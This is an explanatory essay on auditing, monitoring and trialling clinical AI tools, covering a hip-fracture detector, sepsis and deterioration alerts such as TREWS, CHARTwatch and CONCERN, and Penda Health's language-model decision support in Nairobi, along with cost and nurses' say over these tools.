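| Mapping | Traces how an output leads to a decision, and lists what could go wrong | Someone finds out who reads the X-ray after the software, and how soon |
| Collecting documents | Gathers the evidence that already exists | The developer supplies details of the training data and earlier tests |
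| Testing | Examines errors one by one, compares groups of patients and tries difficult cases | Radiologists sort the missed fractures by type and look for a pattern |
| Reflection | Decides whether the risks are acceptable and how to reduce them | The team adds a warning, changes the threshold or rejects the system |
| Follow-up | Plans monitoring and the next audit | The hospital repeats the tests after it replaces a scanner |

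Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried the audit on a hip-fracture detector that an Australian team had developed. On X-rays from the hospital where the team had trained it, the system had an AUROC of 99.4%, compared with 96.9% for five radiologists. On X-rays from a US hospital, its AUROC was 98.0%. Many evaluators would have stopped there and concluded that the system was better than radiologists and worked abroad.

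One of the two serious problems the audit found was that the original threshold did not suit the American images. A high AUROC can hide this because it measures only how well the model ranks broken hips above healthy ones. Suppose broken hips score above 70 at the first hospital but between 50 and 80 at the second, and healthy hips score below 40 at both. The ranking is perfect at both hospitals, but a threshold of 60 would catch every fracture at the first and miss many at the second. A silent trial at the second hospital would give its staff the scores they need to choose a new threshold.

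The system also made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those affected by Paget's disease, which makes bones thick and misshapen. A developer with only images and fracture labels would probably not have thought to test patients with the disease separately. A radiologist would recognise it on the X-ray and know that it is more common in old people, who also break their hips most often. The hospital could then tell staff to read these patients' X-rays without relying on the software.

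Oakden-Rayner helped to design the audit, and the team tested a system that was not yet in clinical use. The results therefore show that an audit can find dangerous faults, but not that it prevents injuries. Some problems appear only in practice. *The Application of Design Thinking in Developing a Deep Learning Algorithm* describes a different hip-fracture detector, which was trained on 4,235 X-rays. It was 91% accurate in a first test of 100 patients, but the researchers found several limitations once an emergency department was using it.

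### A standing team at the Mayo Clinic

Someone has to keep checking a system after it goes live. At two Mayo Clinic hospitals in Minnesota, a model called Control Tower estimates which inpatients need palliative care (relief from the symptoms of serious illness). The data scientists who built the model also maintain it, according to *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* by Faust, Wilson and colleagues.

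Four of them take month-long turns on duty. Every Monday and Thursday, the person on duty opens a dashboard that compares the last two weeks' scores and 126 inputs with the training data. The Monday check picks up weekend problems, and the Thursday check leaves time for repairs before the next weekend. A check takes 5 to 10 minutes if nothing is wrong. The model's developer doesn't take a turn, because they have to be free to retrain it.

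The team sends the palliative care staff colour-coded messages about the tool's status. Blue means everything is working, and green means there has been a small change to the screen. Yellow means staff should use the scores with caution, for instance because they are a day old. Red means they should stop using the tool until someone has repaired it.

The dashboard once showed a gradual fall in troponin tests because the hospital had started using a new laboratory code that the model did not recognise. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the old input. If the assay had changed along with the code, the data scientists would have needed someone from the laboratory or the wards to warn them.

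The team also could not monitor concept shift, the kind that input monitors are worst at finding. To check the model's accuracy, it needed data on which patients actually received palliative care, which it planned to collect but did not because it took on other work. Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues (2024), in *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, recommend giving every model an "operational home", a team responsible for keeping it running. Their ideal team includes clinicians, a data scientist, a machine-learning engineer and IT staff. At one of their hospitals, the record contained about ten variables for blood pressure, and choosing among them takes both technical and clinical knowledge.

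### Fewer deaths in Toronto

Few studies of such systems measure their effects on patients. In *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, only 3 of 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care reported clinical outcomes.

CHARTwatch, at St Michael's Hospital in Toronto, warns staff when a patient on the general medicine wards is likely to die or need intensive care. Doctors, nurses and data scientists worked closely together to develop it. In *Implementing machine learning in medicine* (Verma, Murray and colleagues, 2021), the same group had advised other hospitals to start from problems that users identify. Each high-risk alert came with an agreed response, according to *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model*, and nurses used the risk levels to decide who should look after which patients.

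Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) compared admissions before and after the hospital introduced CHARTwatch. The death rate among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, a relative reduction of 26% after adjustment for differences between patients. Patient Safety Learning's *Clinical evaluation of a machine learning–based early warning system for patient deterioration* (2024) repeats the 26% figure, the study's headline result.

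The study's control group makes that figure less impressive. The researchers compared 13,649 admissions to general medicine with 8,470 to specialist wards that did not receive the alerts, where deaths also fell, from 2.1% to 1.9%. After allowing for this, they estimated a 21% reduction, with a margin of error from a 50% reduction to a 24% increase. CHARTwatch may well have saved lives, but the result is also consistent with no effect.

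The alerts also ran during the pandemic, from late 2020 to mid-2022, while most of the earlier period came before it. Verma led both the development of the system and the study. The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises medical research, reviewed the results with the hospital network's director of AI commercialisation as its guest.

### Confirmed alerts at Johns Hopkins

TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University, asks a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. A 2022 study of its use in five hospitals analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. That is a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies that about 14% of these patients died, compared with about 18% of the others.

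All the patients compared had TREWS, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without it. Patients whose alerts went unanswered may have had small or overstretched teams, which could have harmed them anyway, as Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out. The researchers adjusted for many such differences but couldn't adjust for those they hadn't measured. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, makes the same objection, that the clinicians' responses weren't randomly assigned.

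Interviews give some idea of why clinicians answered the alerts. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, researchers spoke to 20 people who used TREWS every day at a community hospital. They mostly saw it as a partner rather than a substitute for their own judgement. They came to trust it through experience and colleagues' endorsement, without knowing much about machine learning.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 comment, contrasts TREWS with the first version of Epic's sepsis model. It argues that designing TREWS with nurses and intensive care doctors was probably a major reason for its better results, but acknowledges that the two systems also differ in their training data, definition of sepsis and institutional support. They differ in accuracy too, which alone can matter a great deal, because a good team can't make up for a model that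 gives sick and healthy patients similar scores. Edelson and colleagues (2024) ran six warning scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays and found that accuracy varied widely, with a simple public score doing better than one of the AI models.

### Randomised trials

Two trials avoid the weaknesses of before-and-after comparisons. In Thailand, researchers randomly assigned groups of patients at one hospital to a machine-learning sepsis alert or to ordinary care. About 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the ordinary-care group. Staff acted faster with the alert, but faster treatment is useful only if the right patients get the drugs.

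The larger trial tested CONCERN, a US system that looks for signs of worry in nurses' records, such as more frequent checks of a patient's vital signs. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) reports results from 74 hospital units that researchers randomly assigned to have the system or not. Among about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in units without it, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter, perhaps because staff acted sooner.

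CONCERN builds nurses' knowledge into its model by deliberately using a signal that would be label leakage in a sepsis alert. A nurse who checks a patient every hour already knows that she is worried, but the doctor may not, and the system passes her concern on. The CONCERN trial is the best evidence so far that a system built around clinicians' expertise can reduce deaths, although it compared CONCERN with ordinary care and not with a system built without clinicians' input. Rossetti (2026) discloses that she is an inventor on a patent application for the technology.

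### A changed rollout in Nairobi

The most informative study on joint work took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult sends the officers' notes to a language model during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow is optional advice, and red is a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but may overrule.

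Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how clinicians' habits changed the design. The developers first planned to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. The developers changed the check to run each time the clinician finished a part of the notes. They also added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

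In January 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. It ran silently for the other half, so Penda could see which warnings they would have received. After a month, both groups were leaving between 35% and 40% of visits with an unresolved red warning, and the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the warnings.

Penda's staff went to every clinic to watch. The software had become slow because so many people were using it at once, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians were writing their notes after the patient had already collected the medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits, and each clinician received their own figure for unresolved warnings and their rank among the other clinicians. The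 share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the group without it.

Independent doctors then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how many fewer errors the AI group made than the other group.

| Type of error | First month | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
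| Choosing tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

In the second period, the raters found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. Both rates are high partly because the raters were strict, and they often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. They also saw only the notes, so the tool could have made care look better than it was by prompting clinicians to write fuller notes. Patients' reports gave weaker evidence of a benefit. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and over 60% of patients did not answer the call.

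OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. Penda found no case where the tool's advice caused harm. Its quality team had earlier reviewed 100 visits that used a previous version and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. With a sample of that size, the true rate of harmful advice could still be as high as 3% of visits, or about 30 a day across Penda's clinics.

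### How to isolate the effect of the team

The two columns of the Penda table come closer than any other result to measuring the effect of joint work. The language model was the same in both periods, yet the reduction in treatment errors tripled, while the benefit for choosing tests got slightly smaller. But by the second period, clinicians had also had a month's practice and the software had become faster. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between the two treatment figures about 7% of the time.

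In a better study, a hospital group might randomly assign its wards to one of four arrangements and count the deaths per 1,000 patients.

| | No joint team | Joint team |
|---|---|---|
| No AI alerts | 20 | 18 |
| AI alerts | 19 | 15 |

Most published studies compare the equivalent of the top left with the bottom right. In this example, researchers making that comparison would find five fewer deaths and probably credit the AI. But the AI alone prevents only one death. The team prevents two without any alerts, because it teaches staff to respond faster to patients who are getting worse. Preventing the other two requires both the AI and the team.

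To measure what a joint team adds to an AI system, researchers need to compare wards that run the same model with and without the team. All the wards would get the vendor's usual installation and support, and half would also get a team of clinicians and engineers who review cases, adjust thresholds and fix problems. The trial would need about 16,000 patients in each group to distinguish 15 deaths per 1,000 patients from 19 with reasonable certainty, and more if patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

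Penda could have run a smaller version at little extra cost. It began coaching at all its clinics in March, but it could have started at a randomly chosen half and added the rest a few weeks later. Some clinicians work at more than one clinic, which would have made the difference between the two groups harder to see. Even so, the comparison would have separated the effect of coaching from the effects of practice and faster software.

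A similar approach can isolate the effect of the AI instead of the team's. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, describes a study that compared 94 nursing homes whose record software had an AI feature with 124 that used the same software without it. The homes were not randomly assigned, but because both groups used the same software, the researchers did not mistake its effects for those of the AI.

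### What it costs, and who pays

Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports that Stanford spent 115 staff hours over eight to ten months auditing two models for fairness and reliability. At that rate, a hospital with 100 algorithms, about as many as Duke manages, would need 5,750 hours, or roughly three people working full time for a year. The audits would start going out of date before the staff had finished.

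Routine monitoring takes less time. The Mayo Clinic's two checks a week take 9 to 17 hours a year for one model if nothing goes wrong. But the dashboard took six months to build, and repairs can take much longer than checks. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, asked whether AI would be viable if it improved care but raised the cost of care by 20%.

Hospitals bear most of this cost, and they duplicate much of each other's work. A vendor can sell the same model to 500 hospitals, each of which then has to check it. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. He was probably too harsh on the biggest academic centres, but a rural hospital with two IT staff and no data scientist has little chance of validating one. It could share a team with neighbouring hospitals or pay the vendor to monitor the model.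 Paying the vendor is simpler, but it leaves the vendor to judge its own product.

Joint work takes time from frontline clinicians. At Penda, they had to change when they wrote their notes, and some spent part of each week coaching colleagues. Penda's experience is encouraging for hospitals without much money, because joint work succeeded there in ordinary clinics in Nairobi. But Penda already had electronic records, a quality team and years of experience with simpler decision tools, so a clinic that starts with paper records would have much more to do.

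### Who has the final say

Developers can consult clinicians at length and still leave them no power to refuse the resulting tool. This is the central complaint of *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a November report from the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the industry. Wells and Park write that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. They examine a scheduling tool, a patient-monitoring device and Epic's charting software, and argue that technical benchmarks are not enough to judge such tools, because the tools also shift power away from nurses.

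Wells and Park based their inventory of tools on focus groups, a workshop and news and industry sources. These are good ways to learn what nurses encounter, but they can't show how often it happens. For the claim about responsibility, they cite a 2024 survey by the union National Nurses United and the magazine article about Adam Hart. Advisory Board (2024) reports that 40% of surveyed nurses at workplaces with automated risk predictions said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement, and 60% of all respondents did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The union opposes much of this technology, and nurses who share its worries may have been more likely to answer.

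It can be reasonable to prevent nurses from changing a model's score, because if they overwrote it, the hospital would lose the evidence it needs to find out whether the model is wrong. A button for objecting to the score, like the one suggested earlier, preserves that evidence, but nurses also need the freedom to act on their own judgement.

Nurses' organisations want different things. The American Nurses Association said in May 2026 that nurses must be the final authority in all care decisions and must understand how a system produces its output, according to HIT Consultant. A researcher quoted by the University of Minnesota says a nurse who can't tell why an algorithm flagged a patient will find it harder to speak up for that patient. According to Rodrigo in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, National Nurses United would rather have more nurses than new tools.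 The union also wants a federal law that limits the number of patients per nurse. New York's nurses took their own complaints to the City Council in November 2025.

Vendors and hospitals mostly reply that the tools work and that staff remain in charge. Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found its sepsis model improved outcomes, and that its second version performs better. Hart's hospital said that its staff's judgement came first. That may be true of its written policy, but the charge nurse did not treat the alert that way. A better model would make such conflicts rarer, but it would not settle whose judgement prevails when they occur.

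"Final authority" is also too simple a rule. A nurse can't prescribe dopamine or decide alone that a patient does not have sepsis, and clinicians who overrule a system are often mistaken. At Penda, raters found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those ending with a green signal. A narrower rule that let any clinician pause a treatment triggered by an alert until a doctor had seen the patient, without the hospital counting the pause against them, would have covered Hart's case.

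Penda's rankings of individual clinicians got them to take warnings seriously, and care seems to have improved. But a clinician who rightly ignored a wrong warning also slipped down the ranking. Penda could correct for this by having a doctor review a few of each clinician's unresolved warnings every month and not counting those where the clinician was right. This would also give the developers a list of the tool's mistakes.
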